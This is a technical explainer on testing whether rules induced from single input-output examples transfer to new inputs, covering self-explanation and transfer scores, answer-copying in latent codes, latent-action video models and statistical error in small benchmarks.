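# Testing whether a rule induced from an example works on new inputs

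## What it means for a model to induce a rule from an example

Rule induction is the inference of a general rule from particular cases. In machine learning, it often takes the form of a short puzzle in which a model receives an input and an output, has to infer what turned one into the other, and then has to make the same change to a different input. Suppose that 6 becomes 60. "Multiply by 10" fits this example, but so do "add 54" and "always answer 60", and the example alone gives no reason to prefer any of them. The rules give different answers for a second input, such as 7, where multiplying by 10 gives 70, adding 54 gives 61, and the constant rule gives 60.

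Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models*, treat it as a defining feature of induction that several hypotheses may account for everything observed, whereas in deduction the conclusion follows necessarily from the premises. Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024), in *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, point out that if nothing limits a program's complexity, some program will fit any given set of examples, whether or not it is the one that generated them. A perfect fit to the example is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the right rule.

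### The parts of the test

Testing an induced rule requires another example from the same source. The *hidden rule* is the rule that produced the outputs, here multiplication by 10, which the test designer knows but the model is not given. The input 6 and its output 60 form the *support pair*, and the rule the model extracts from them is the *induced rule*. The input 7 and its output 70 form the *query pair*, which is used only for testing. Whatever applies the induced rule to an input is the *executor*. After extraction, the rule stays fixed. The executor applies it to 7, and the tester compares the answer with 70.

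The tester can also run the rule on 6 again to check that it at least reproduces its own example. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from Sungjin Ahn's group at the South Korean university KAIST, calls success on the support pair "self-explainability" and success on the query pair "transferability". Plainer names for the two results are the self-explanation score and the transfer score. "Self-explanation" here means only that a rule reproduces the output of its own example, not that a language model describes its own reasoning or that students study a text by explaining it to themselves.

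Only a rule's outputs matter in the test. "Multiply by 10" and "multiply by 5, then double" count as the same rule because they give the same output for every input. But a single query checks a rule at only one point. The rule "square the number and add 24" also turns 6 into 60. A query of 7 distinguishes it from multiplication by 10, since it gives 73 instead of 70, but a query of 4 does not, since both rules give 40.

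### Codes, clauses and sentences

An induced rule can take a form that people can't read. In Macfarlane and Bonnet's Latent Program Network, the rule is a *latent code*, a list of numbers inside a neural network. The network's encoder produces the code from an input and its output. The decoder takes the code and a new input and generates the new output cell by cell. The decoder is thus the executor, and the code has no meaning apart from what the decoder does with it. Nobody can tell from the numbers whether they stand for "multiply by 10" or "always answer 60", so one has to run the code on another input to find out.

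A rule can also be a program or a clause of formal logic. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, give a small case with two trains. Train 0 has a red car and travels east, and train 1 has a blue car and travels west. A rule that fits is "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car", which in logical notation reads:

eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).

The symbol ":-" means "if", and the comma means "and". The description of a train is the input, and its direction is the output. Searching for such clauses is called inductive logic programming. The goal is to find a hypothesis that, together with the background facts, entails all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The executor here is ordinary software that works out what follows from a clause. Like the numbers, the trains fit more than one rule. "Eastbound if no car is blue" also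 fits both trains, and a train with one red car and one blue car would separate the two rules.

Finally, the rule can be a sentence. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave language models colored-grid puzzles and asked for both the output grid and the rule behind it. For one puzzle, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote, "Remove the topmost and bottommost colored regions, keep all colored regions in between." The executor is harder to identify here, because the same model produced the rule and the grid in a single answer and could in principle have reached the grid without applying the rule. Beger and colleagues compared the rules with the grids by hand and found that the two agreed in over 90% of the cases examined.

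The test is cleaner when a different agent applies the rule. In *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026), which includes puzzles about translating between languages, one agent states the rule in words and another, the "Inferer", applies it to the test inputs, much as a code interpreter runs a program. If the stated rule leaves out a detail, the Inferer has no worked answer to copy it from.

Some models produce no separate rule that a tester could inspect. A language model that receives the support pairs in its prompt and writes the query output directly may have inferred a rule, but that rule exists only in the network's internal activity while it computes the answer. The tester can still check whether the query output is right, but cannot hold the rule fixed and apply it to other inputs.

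### Rules made of parts

Most of the hidden rules in this research have smaller operations as their parts. Baek, Lee and colleagues call these basic operations *primitives*, and define a program as an ordered sequence of them:

τ = (z₁, z₂, …, zₖ)

Each primitive z has a function f that carries it out. To run the program on an input x, the executor applies the functions in order, each to the result of the one before:

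y = fₖ(… f₂(f₁(x)) …)

One of their three test domains is arithmetic, with the primitives ×2, ×3, ×5 and ×7. "Multiply by 10" is the program ×2, ×5, which takes 6 to 12 and then to 60. "Add 54" also takes 6 to 60, but no sequence of these primitives can express it. The choice of primitives therefore settles part of the ambiguity, but only for someone who has the list. The learner has to work out the operations without it, so it could initially settle on one that the designers never used.

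Their GridWorld domain works the same way, with one object on a 10 × 10 grid and four primitives that move it one cell up, down, left or right. The order of the primitives in a program can change the result. In their image-editing domain, for example, one primitive turns the picture a quarter turn clockwise and another puts a gray square over its top-left quarter. If the program turns the picture first, the square ends up at the top left, but if it adds the square first, the turn moves the square to the top right.

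The number of possible programs grows quickly with length. Four primitives make 64 sequences of length three and 4,096 of length six, although in the arithmetic domain those 4,096 sequences amount to only 84 different rules because the order of multiplication does not matter. A model that stores every whole transformation separately will soon encounter one it has not stored, whereas a model that has learned the primitives can in principle build the new rule from them. This is the main reason the KAIST group cares about programs rather than rules in general.

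*BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, adds the choice of which object to change. Scenes in its benchmark may contain several objects, and each step of a program pairs a primitive with a selector, such as "the topmost one", that picks out the object. A model can then get the operation right and still apply it to the wrong object.

### How this differs from held-out testing

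The standard safeguard against memorization in machine learning is to train a model on one part of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest. This tests the model as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the model uses a particular rule, because any internal method that produces correct answers would score well.

A test of an induced rule is narrower than an ordinary held-out test because it evaluates a single rule, extracted from one example and then frozen. In an ordinary held-out test, the model gets a new input without its answer, whereas in a rule-induction test it gets both, such as 6 and 60, because it needs both to infer the change. Reproducing 60 therefore shows little. The rule is tested only when it is applied to another input, such as 7, without the answer being provided.

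The KAIST researchers nest the two procedures. They train a network on some hidden programs and test it on others, which is ordinary held-out testing. Each test item also consists of a support pair, from which the network induces the rule, and a separate query pair, which tests that rule.

*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) compares how accurately four older open-weight language models label new cases of a concept with how accurately they state the concept when asked separately. The study used 48 artificial concepts, each defined by requirements on attributes with low, medium or high values. Depending on the concept, a case had to meet all the requirements, at least one, or at least a set number. The models first received 100 or 200 labeled examples, enough to single out the concept from all the alternatives under consideration. They often labeled new cases accurately but stated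 the concept wrongly, typically by including irrelevant attributes or allowing too wide a range of values. The comparison does not exclude the possibility that a model follows a rule it cannot put into words, as people do with grammar. It does show that measuring accuracy on new cases is not a substitute for checking the rule itself.

A transfer test examines the rule and the executor together, so a wrong prediction doesn't show which one failed. Suppose a network correctly infers ×2, ×5 from the support pair, but its learned executor then turns 7 into 14 and 14 into 75 instead of 70. The test fails even though the induced rule is right. This hardly matters when the rule is a logic clause or a computer program, because the software that runs it is exact. The problem arises with latent codes because their executor is also learned, and *BabyTheorist* (Baek et al.) reports that some learned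 primitives had inconsistent effects when the network executed them.

### Learning without groups

In the setting that Baek, Lee and colleagues call Learning-to-Theorize, the training data consist only of separate before-and-after pairs. Each pair comes from a hidden program, but the learner receives no program, list of primitives, label, or indication of which pairs share a rule. For example, the data might contain 6 → 60, 4 → 12, 9 → 90 and 5 → 70. The pairs 6 → 60 and 9 → 90 share a rule, but the data do not mark them as belonging together. The setting is inspired by the view in developmental psychology that young children build theories of how things change well before they have mature language.

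The field's usual arrangement is different. Its best-known example is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). An ARC task shows a few pairs of colored grids that all follow one rule, and the solver must produce the output for a new input grid. The grids measure up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colors, and an answer counts only if the whole grid is correct. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that tasks usually have three to five demonstration pairs and one test input, occasionally two. ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark, kept this format. ARC-AGI-3 replaces it with interactive games, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organizers' technical report, describes as the first major format change since 2019.

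An ARC-style version of the number puzzle would present 6 → 60 and 9 → 90 together and ask for the output for 7. The second pair rules out "add 54", which would give 63, and "always answer 60" before the model is tested on 7. Grouping also helps during training. Macfarlane and Bonnet train their network to predict each output in a group from a code extracted from the *other* pairs, so the code never contains the answer. Baek, Lee and colleagues conclude that grouping "acts as supervision" because it helps the learner separate the rule from the details of a particular example.

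The researchers argue for doing without groups because somebody has to assemble them, whereas any recording contains ungrouped pairs. For example, two frames from a video, some moments apart, make a before and an after. The format would permit using such pairs, but the experiments in both KAIST papers use synthetic changes to small grids, integers and small photographs, made by hidden programs that the researchers wrote.

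Learning-to-Theorize removes the grouping by rule only in training. At test time, a support pair and a query pair still share a rule by design, and each *BabyTheorist* test task provides two to five support pairs to make the intended rule less ambiguous. Removing the groups from training also removes the protection that Macfarlane and Bonnet rely on. When each pair stands alone, the network has to extract a rule from 6 and 60 and then use that rule to turn 6 into 60, so it has access to the answer while it forms the rule.

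## The two-step test and its two scores

Let (x₁, y₁) be the support pair and (x₂, y₂) the query pair. The procedure below condenses the evaluation algorithm that Baek and colleagues give in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*:

```
Step 1: induce the rule
    rule ← induce(x₁, y₁)

Step 2: run the frozen rule on both inputs
    ŷ₁ ← execute(rule, x₁)
    ŷ₂ ← execute(rule, x₂)

Compare with the true outputs
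    self-explanation ← d(ŷ₁, y₁)
    transfer         ← d(ŷ₂, y₂)
```

The hat marks a prediction, and d is whatever measure compares a prediction with the true output.

In the paper's own model, the Neural Theorizer (NEO), a network builds the rule one primitive at a time. At each step it receives the current state and the target y₁ and picks the next primitive. For 6 → 60, it might pick ×2, which gives 12, and then ×5, which gives 60. It continues for a preset maximum number of steps. The algorithm then cuts the program at the point where the reconstruction error, weighted by program length, is lowest. Here it would keep ×2 and ×5 and drop any later primitives.

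Once the rule is frozen, the algorithm replays ×2 and ×5 on 7 without running the network that selected them. If the network could select operations again with 70 as its target, it would be explaining a second pair from scratch. Success would then show that the model can explain pairs one at a time, which the self-explanation score already measures.

### What must stay sealed

The tester may use the query output y₂ only for the comparison, after the rule is final. Suppose a model proposes three rules for 6 → 60: "multiply by 10", "add 54" and "always answer 60". If the tester runs all three on 7 and keeps the one that gives 70, the model gets a perfect transfer score without having chosen the right rule itself. Choosing among candidates by how well they fit the support pairs is legitimate, since the model already has those outputs, but it inflates the self-explanation score because the rule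 was selected using the same check.

*Learning to Theorize* fixes the rule before using the query input x₂, but other methods use x₂ earlier. *MADIL* (2025), a program-search method for ARC, can discard candidate rules that fail to parse the test input. The paper argues that ARC competitions supply the test inputs along with the examples, just as a person taking an IQ test sees the unsolved item while working out the rule. Using x₂ this way is fair as long as y₂ stays hidden, but it makes the task somewhat easier, so results with and without access to x₂ are not directly comparable.

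Query outputs can also leak in through the choice of settings. For *BabyTheorist*, Baek and colleagues built a diagnostic program that is given the true primitives and an exact executor, so it only has to search for the right sequence. It never uses a query output to find a rule. But the researchers chose its training settings and search width using scores on the public evaluation tasks, and they warn against reading its results as performance on an untouched test set.

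### One definition, two directions

The last two lines of the procedure define both scores for a single task, and each score for a test set is the average over its tasks. The definition does not specify d, and Baek and colleagues choose it by domain. In GridWorld and arithmetic, they use exact match, so the average is an accuracy and higher is better. In image editing, they use the difference between predicted and true pixel values, so the average is an error and lower is better.

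Scores in the image domain and in arithmetic both lie between 0 and 1 and appear under the same two column headings, so they are easy to misread. A transfer score of 0.12 is good in the image domain, but in arithmetic it would mean that 88% of the predictions were wrong.

### Four possible outcomes

With exact match, each prediction is simply right or wrong, so every task ends in one of four ways.

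If both predictions are right, the induced rule agrees with the hidden rule on two inputs. A correct rule should produce this result, but a wrong rule can too if it happens to agree with the hidden rule on the query.

If the rule reproduces only its own example, it may have stored the answer 60 instead of the change. It may also be a reasonable but wrong reading, such as "add 54", of an ambiguous example, or a correct rule that a learned executor applies badly to the new input. The wrong answer can help distinguish these cases. For a query of 7, an output of 60 suggests a stored answer and 61 suggests "add 54", while 75 fits neither and may be an execution error.

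If both predictions are wrong, the model has not found a rule that its executor can run successfully. It may lack a primitive the rule needs, or its search may have stopped too early. Some methods make this failure visible in their output. For example, the diagnostic program for *BabyTheorist* returns the query input unchanged when it finds no program that fits the supports, and this counts as a wrong answer.

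A rule can also fail on its own example and still get the query right. This can happen when a learned executor makes a mistake on the support input. Suppose the model correctly infers ×2, ×5, but the executor turns the support input 6 into 12 and then 61 instead of 60. It can still correctly turn the query input 7 into 14 and then 70. A wrong rule can also get the query right by coincidence. For example, "add 63" turns 6 into 69, which is wrong, and 7 into 70, which is right.

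An executor can get the query right after missing at least one support pair, and this becomes more common when a task has several support pairs and the tester requires all of them to be right. If an executor carries out a correct rule correctly on 90% of inputs, independently for each input, it gets the query right in 90% of tasks but all three supports right in only 73%. Baek and colleagues report results for a baseline that stores each rule as a single entry in a learned codebook. On single-object tasks whose hidden program has one step, it got every support right in 74.0% of tasks and the query right in 75.5%. In 8.5% of tasks, it got every support right but the query wrong. It therefore got both parts right in 65.5% of tasks, and in another 10% it got the query right after missing at least one support.

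### The gap and the conditional rates

Researchers combine the four counts in several ways. Let a be the number of tasks with both parts right, b the number with only the support right, c the number with only the query right, and N the total. Where a task has several supports, "support right" means that all of them are right. Then:

gap = self-explanation score − transfer score = (b − c) / N

query accuracy given a right support = a / (a + b)

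share of all tasks with the support right and the query wrong = b / N

When d is an error, the gap is the transfer error minus the self-explanation error, so a positive gap still means worse performance on the new input.

The table applies these measures to two invented models that attempt the same 100 tasks.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 27 |
| Support only | 30 | 3 |
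| Query only | 5 | 8 |
| Neither | 15 | 62 |
| Self-explanation score | 80% | 30% |
| Transfer score | 55% | 35% |
| Gap | 25 points | −5 points |
| Query accuracy given a right support | 62.5% | 90% |
| Share with support right, query wrong | 30% | 3% |

Model B scores better on all three derived measures but answers 20 fewer queries correctly. Its gap is small because it explains few examples. Two kinds of failure also cancel out in the gap. A model with 20 support-only tasks and 20 query-only tasks has a gap of zero, even though a fifth of its tasks show the failure the test is meant to detect.

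The conditional rates cover different sets of tasks. Model A's 62.5% covers the 80 tasks whose support it explained, and Model B's 90% covers only 30. Suppose those 30 are the easy tasks with one-step programs, and that Model A also explains all of their supports and answers 28 of their queries correctly. On these tasks, Model A scores 93% and Model B 90%. Model A's overall rate is lower only because it also explained the supports of 50 harder tasks, where it answered 22 queries correctly.

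Baek and colleagues report a similar case in *BabyTheorist* and caution that "conditional cohorts differ by model". In a mode with two objects per scene, NEO and the codebook baseline have almost the same query accuracy on tasks where they got all supports right, 52.7% and 51.8%. But NEO got all supports right in 39% of tasks and the baseline in 11%, and NEO answered more than twice as many queries correctly overall. A fair conditional comparison uses only the tasks whose supports both models explained. The share of all tasks, b / N, has the same denominator for every model, but it is also low for a model that rarely explains the supports, so it should be reported with the transfer score.

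### Sampling error

A score on a limited number of tasks is an estimate of how the model would do on all tasks of that kind. If a model solves a proportion p of n independent tasks, the standard error of that proportion is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, solved 58% of 100 first-level tasks in one mode of *BabyTheorist*. The standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval of roughly two standard errors either way runs from 48% to 68%. That whole interval is below the benchmark's pass mark of 80%, but the score is too imprecise for finer comparisons. The model scored 68% at the second level, but the standard error of the difference between the two scores is nearly 7 points, so this is weak evidence that the second level is easier.

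The usual interval is also a little too narrow at this size. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many small benchmarks with known true accuracies and found that nominal 95% intervals on 100 questions contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when a model gets every query wrong or every query right. A model that solves none of 100 queries gets a standard error of zero, as if its true accuracy were certain to be zero. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend as an alternative, runs from 0 to 3.7% for the same result. The difference matters here because transfer scores at or near zero are common in this research.

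The self-explanation and transfer scores come from the same tasks, so the standard error of the gap between them should be computed from the difference within each task. That difference is +1 if the rule works only on the support examples, −1 if it works only on the query, and 0 otherwise. For the invented Model A, the gap is 25 points with a standard error of about 5.4. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 6.4.

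A large number of tasks can also mislead when many of them share a hidden program. One GridWorld test in *Learning to Theorize* has thousands of tasks but only six hidden programs, all held out of training. If a model cannot express one of the six, roughly a sixth of the tasks fail together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to correct the standard error for related questions, and finds that the corrected value can be more than three times the naive one on real benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues show that even the corrected intervals are unreliable when there are very few groups of related questions.

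For trained networks, differences between training runs can affect a score more than the sample of tasks does. The codebook baseline's query accuracy of 75.5% is an average over three runs with 2,944 tasks each. The sampling error for one run is about 0.8 points, but the standard deviation between the runs is 8 points.

### What a useless rule would score

A score is more informative when the reader knows what a model could score without learning any rule. *CLAW* (Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a network that infers actions from video can fail to learn them. The latent code can become a copy of the next frame, so that the network predicts well without learning what the action was. Or the code can become uninformative, and the network ignores it and predicts from the current frame alone. A tester can work out a reference score for each case.

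A rule that always repeats y₁ has a perfect self-explanation score. Its transfer score under exact match is zero if x₁ and x₂ differ and the hidden rule is one-to-one, like multiplication by 10, because a one-to-one rule never gives two different inputs the same output. Covering the top-left quarter of a picture with a gray square is not one-to-one, since two pictures that differ only in that quarter become identical, and repeating y₁ would then be correct. When d is a pixel error, repeating y₁ also earns partial credit wherever the two outputs look alike. In these cases the tester has to compute the repeated answer's score on the test set.

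Under exact match, leaving the input unchanged scores zero as long as every task involves a visible change, which the *BabyTheorist* generator enforces. For image editing, Baek and colleagues report that the unchanged input has an error of 0.212 on new combinations of edits and 0.271 on longer sequences, which alter the pictures more. NEO's transfer errors on these tests are between 0.09 and 0.13. A baseline that represents the whole rule as one continuous code has errors of 0.17 to 0.18 on the new combinations, which is only slightly better than leaving the input unchanged. Without that reference score, the baseline's result could be mistaken for a moderate success.

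A model whose executor ignores the rule is harder to spot, because its gap can be zero. Amarnath R (2026), in *Action Transfer Across Character Body Plans in Latent-Action World Models*, examines this problem with animated characters. A network infers an action from one character, such as a jumping deer, and applies it to another, such as a bear. The prediction can then be compared with real footage of the bear jumping. The usual score measures how much of the possible improvement over an unchanged frame the transferred action achieves:

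usual gain = (E_copy − E_transfer) / (E_copy − E_own)

Here E_copy is the error from leaving the frame unchanged, E_transfer is the error when using the deer's jump, and E_own is the error when using the action inferred from the bear's own footage. If the network ignores the action, E_transfer equals E_own and the gain is 1, a perfect score.

Amarnath R replaces the unchanged frame with the average error from the deer's *other* actions, such as running or falling:

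action-specific score = (E_wrong − E_transfer) / (E_wrong − E_own)

Suppose a model has errors of 0.010 for the bear's own action, 0.014 for the deer's jump, 0.020 for the deer's other actions and 0.030 for the unchanged frame. Its usual gain is 0.8 and its action-specific score is 0.6. A model that ignores the action might have an error of 0.012 whichever action it receives. Its usual gain is 1.0, higher than the first model's, but its action-specific score is undefined because the denominator is zero. The new score has to leave out such cases, so it is another conditional measure. To cover all cases, Amarnath R also counts how often the correct action gives a lower error than every wrong one. The same control works for any induced rule, by running rules from unrelated support pairs on x₂ and checking that they do worse.

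All of these comparisons require the true query output, except the unchanged input's score under exact match. Ordinary video rarely shows a second scene undergoing exactly the same action, so this output is usually unavailable. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) uses a round trip instead. The model infers an action from video A, applies it to video B, infers an action again from the generated result, and applies that action to video A, where the true outcome is known.

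A model that copies the answer can still pass this round-trip test. Given 6 → 60, it stores "always answer 60", which gives 60 when applied to 7. Given 7 → 60, it stores the same rule, which gives 60 when applied to 6, a perfect match. If the true output for 7, which is 70, had been available, it would have exposed the error at the first step. The paper therefore tests for copying separately, by swapping the endings of different videos and measuring how much the prediction error rises. A code that had stored the next frame would predict the swapped ending about as well as the real one.

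## How a rule can store the answer instead of the change

A network that trains on separate pairs usually learns by reconstruction. As in the Latent Program Network, an encoder e produces a code c from the input x and the output y, and a decoder D acts as the executor. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average error:

```
c = e(x, y)
ŷ = D(x, c)
loss = average of d(ŷ, y) over the training pairs
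```

In the intended solution, c stands for the hidden rule and D applies it to x. If both work perfectly, the loss is zero. A much simpler pair of functions also brings it to zero:

```
e(x, y) = y
D(x, c) = c
```

The encoder e can copy the output y into the code, and the decoder D can return the code without using x. The prediction ŷ then equals y for every pair, whatever rule produced it. The self-explanation score makes the same comparison as the loss, so it is also perfect, even for hidden rules that never occurred in training. Holding out some rules is therefore not enough to reveal the problem. Testing on a query pair (x₂, y₂) reveals it because D(x₂, e(x₁, y₁)) equals y₁ for any x₂, which is wrong whenever y₂ differs from y₁.

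More training pairs don't help either. The loss scores each pair with its own code and never compares the codes of two pairs. It is the same whether 6 → 60 and 9 → 90 share the code "multiply by 10" or have the separate codes 60 and 90. In the grouped training that Macfarlane and Bonnet use, the code from the first pair has to predict the second output, so a stored 60 would miss 90 by 30.

A code can also copy only part of the answer. Suppose an object on a grid moves two columns right, from column 2 to column 4, and one row up. The code could stand for "end in column 4, one row up", which takes the column from the answer and the row from the change. This rule reproduces its own example, but it gets the query right only if the second object also starts in column 2.

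### How much a code can hold

Limiting the size of the code is the obvious countermeasure, and GridWorld is small enough to calculate what a limit would do. In the version that Baek and colleagues use for training, one object on a 10 × 10 grid makes one to three moves of one cell each. Storing its final position takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, because the grid has 100 cells. Storing the change in position takes log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible changes: 4 that leave the object one cell from its start, 8 that leave it two cells away and 12 that leave it three cells away. This count ignores the walls and leaves out programs that return the object to its start, such as up and then down.

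A codebook is a fixed list of symbols from which the encoder must pick one. With 24 symbols, the encoder can assign one to each change, so the decoder can get every pair right. If the symbols stood for final positions instead, they would cover only 24 of the 100 cells, and a decoder that ignored x would be right at most 24% of the time if all final positions were equally common. Using the symbols for changes gives a lower loss, so training leads to that solution. With 100 symbols, both solutions reach zero loss again.

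A continuous code has no such limit. A single number with two decimals can identify any cell, for example 0.73 for column 7 and row 3, and the same number could instead encode a change. The continuous baseline in the KAIST experiments is trained with a penalty on the information in the code, which in principle favors storing the change because it takes two fewer bits than the answer. Its codes still reproduce their own examples almost perfectly on familiar programs, but they almost never transfer to new inputs. Baek and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the codes store details of the particular output.

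However, the calculation assumes that a copying decoder ignores x, and a decoder that uses x needs much less information to find the answer. If we number the columns and rows from 0 to 9 and label every cell with the remainder of 3 × column + 4 × row after division by 25, then any cell and the 24 cells within three steps of it all have different labels. A codebook of 25 symbols could therefore store the label of the *final* cell, and a decoder that has the starting cell would find the only cell within three steps with that label.

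Suppose an object moves from column 2, row 5 to column 4, row 6. The final cell is the only one within three steps of the start with the label 11, so the code 11 identifies it. For a second object in column 6, row 3, the right answer is column 8, row 4, but the code 11 gives column 8, row 3, because that is the cell within reach with that label. The code gets its own example right and the query wrong. It works on a new input only when the new starting cell has the same label as the original one, which happens about one time in 25. A small codebook can therefore store the answer in a shortened form. A network is unlikely to find such a contrived labeling, and the codebook baseline in the KAIST study does transfer well on the programs it was trained on. But the network's tendency to learn simpler solutions is what prevents this kind of copying, since a small codebook is not enough to prevent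 it.

The calculation also depends on the task. If a rule is a sequence of symbols, four possible symbols in each of four places make 256 sequences, more than enough for 100 cells. A small code favors copying if the outputs have fewer possible values than the rules. In the train puzzles, the output is only "east" or "west", so one bit stores the answer, while a rule about the colors of the cars needs more than one bit.

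### Latent actions in video

Researchers who want to train robots from video encountered the same problem independently. Ordinary video shows what happened but not the commands that caused it, and recording robot commands is expensive. A *latent-action model* is meant to infer the missing actions. Its encoder turns two consecutive frames into a code, the latent action, and its decoder predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. Each pair of frames is a support pair, and the loss is the reconstruction loss above. The KAIST group modeled its baselines on latent-action models, with the codebook baseline corresponding to LAPO and Genie and the continuous one to AdaWorld.

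Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, prove that in a simplified model, the code always contains something about the next frame besides the action. They divide the state of the world into a part s that the agent controls, such as the position of a robot arm, and a part ξ that changes independently of the agent, such as people in the background. The next frame o′ is then the current frame o plus the effect q of the action and the effect ε of the background change. Encoder and decoder are linear, with matrices A, B, C and D that training can choose freely:

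```
o′ = o + q + ε
z  = Co + Do′        (encoder)
ô′ = Ao + Bz         (decoder)
loss = average of ‖o′ − ô′‖²
```

The code z has far fewer numbers than a frame. According to Proposition 4.2, if the background can vary in every direction of the frame space, the code in every solution with the lowest possible loss depends on the next background state ξ′.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best solution had a code that did not depend on ξ′. The code can affect the prediction only in the directions that B can produce. In those directions, the real next frame varies with ξ′ but the prediction does not, so some error remains. We can keep A and B but replace the encoder with one that computes o′ − Ao, the part of the next frame that the decoder would miss without a code, and passes on as much of it as B can use. The error in those directions then falls to zero, and the error in all other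 directions is unchanged. The new solution has a lower loss, so the first one was not the best.

The proposition applies only to linear networks and does not specify how much of the next frame ends up in the code. The amount could be small. When Lee and colleagues made the background change more often in simulations with the linear model, the code depended more on the next background, and the true action became harder to read from the code.

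Another experiment, which used a nonlinear network with a codebook of only five symbols, bears on the capacity argument. The frames are 4 × 4 grids in which a square moves in the top three rows, while each of the four pixels in the bottom row turns on or off at random at each step. Five symbols are enough to encode the four possible moves. But the square follows a fixed path, so the decoder can predict the next move from the current frame without the code. As the random pixels became brighter, the model predicted them better, which is possible only if the code carries information about them. Five symbols cannot distinguish all 16 patterns of the bottom row, but they can carry some information about them. A small code favors storing the change only if the decoder cannot work out the change without the code.

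### Swapping the next frame

Lee and colleagues looked for the same problem in a larger system, LAPA, a latent-action model for robots. They used recordings of a robot arm, along with edited copies from a second dataset in which a simulated arm of a different type makes the same movements. They gave the encoder the current frame with the original arm and the next frame with the substitute arm. The decoder then received the same current frame and the resulting code. If the code held only the movement, the decoder would draw the original arm in its new position.

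The model's prediction was closer to the substitute arm than to the original. The researchers measured this with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic score on which a drop of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error. Against the frame with the original arm, the prediction scored 7.3 decibels lower than in ordinary use, which is about five times the squared error. Against the frame with the substitute arm, it scored only 1.9 decibels lower than when the model received the edited video throughout. Using edited video throughout lowered the score by 1.4 decibels, so the substitute arm's unfamiliar look does not explain the 7.3-decibel drop.

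In the version of LAPA that Ayalew and colleagues used, each code consists of four symbols from a vocabulary of eight, which gives 4,096 possible codes, or 12 bits per code. This is enough to indicate which of a few robots the next frame shows, and the decoder can fill in the rest from what it learned in training, even though 12 bits are far too few to store an image.

A weakness of this test is that the arm in the swapped pair changes into a different arm, so a code that accurately described the whole change would also lead the decoder to draw the substitute. The result shows that LAPA's code *can* carry the next frame's appearance and that the decoder uses it, but it doesn't show how much of the code is taken up by appearance when the arm stays the same.

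### Cuts and round trips

*Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, a paper from Meta, applies its two tests, the swapped video endings and the round trip, to models trained on a large collection of YouTube videos. Swapping the endings creates a cut, an abrupt change of scene.

In symbols, with successive frames a and a′ of video A and a frame b of video B, the round trip is:

```
z  = e(a, a′)         infer the action in A
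b̂  = D(b, z)          apply it to B
z′ = e(b, b̂)          infer it again from the result
â  = D(a, z′)         apply it to A

relative loss = error of â / error of D(a, z)
```

The paper compares three ways of restricting the code. *Sparse* codes are trained to have few large entries, *noisy* codes have random noise added to them, and *discrete* codes come from a codebook. Each has a low-capacity and a high-capacity version, and the researchers judge capacity by how well the model predicts a video when it infers the code from the real next frame. The table gives LPIPS errors on Kinetics, a collection of videos of human activities. LPIPS compares images by the features a neural network extracts from them, and lower is better.

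| Code | Capacity | No cut | At a cut | Before round trip | After round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Low | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Sparse | High | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Noisy | Low | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Noisy | High | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Discrete | Low | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Discrete | High | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The error at least doubles at a cut for every model, so none of them can store a whole new scene. The researchers suspect that natural video is too varied for a network to learn this. They add that even a model that could copy the next frame at a cut, where copying is the only solution, might not do so in ordinary video.

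The absolute error at the cut is a better way to rank the models by leakage here than the size of the increase. High-capacity codes have a lower error at the cut than noisy codes, 0.54 instead of 0.69, and the paper's sample images show that more of the new scene comes through as capacity grows. Their error rises by a larger factor, 2.5 instead of 2.1, only because it is so low without a cut, so the larger factor isn't evidence that they leak less.

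The round trip adds between 3% and 34% to the error on Kinetics. In one example, the model infers an action from a man walking to the left and applies it to a video of a flying ball. The ball stops and moves left, and the action inferred from the ball makes the man walk left again. When the researchers applied a walking action to a video of two people, only the person closest to the original walker's position moved. The induced rule is therefore closer to "whatever is at this place moves left" than to "the person walks left". A round trip cannot distinguish these two rules, because it ends in the video where it began.

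### A leakage score with a known maximum

Ayalew and colleagues measure transfer directly, in games where they know which command the player gave. They collect groups of eight transitions that share a command, infer a code from each transition j, and apply it to the starting frame of every other transition k in the group. If M(j, k) is the squared error of that prediction, the leakage of the code is

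```
leakage(j, k) = (M(j, k) − M(j, j)) / (M(j, k) + M(j, j))
```

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score lies between −1 and 1. It is 0 if the code works equally well in both places, and 0.5 if the error is three times as large in the new place. The reported figure is an average over 200 groups.

Two artificial models serve as reference points for the leakage scale. One uses the complete next frame as its code. It has no error on the transition that the frame came from and a large error everywhere else, so its leakage is 1. The other outputs the correct next frame for each place and has a leakage of 0.

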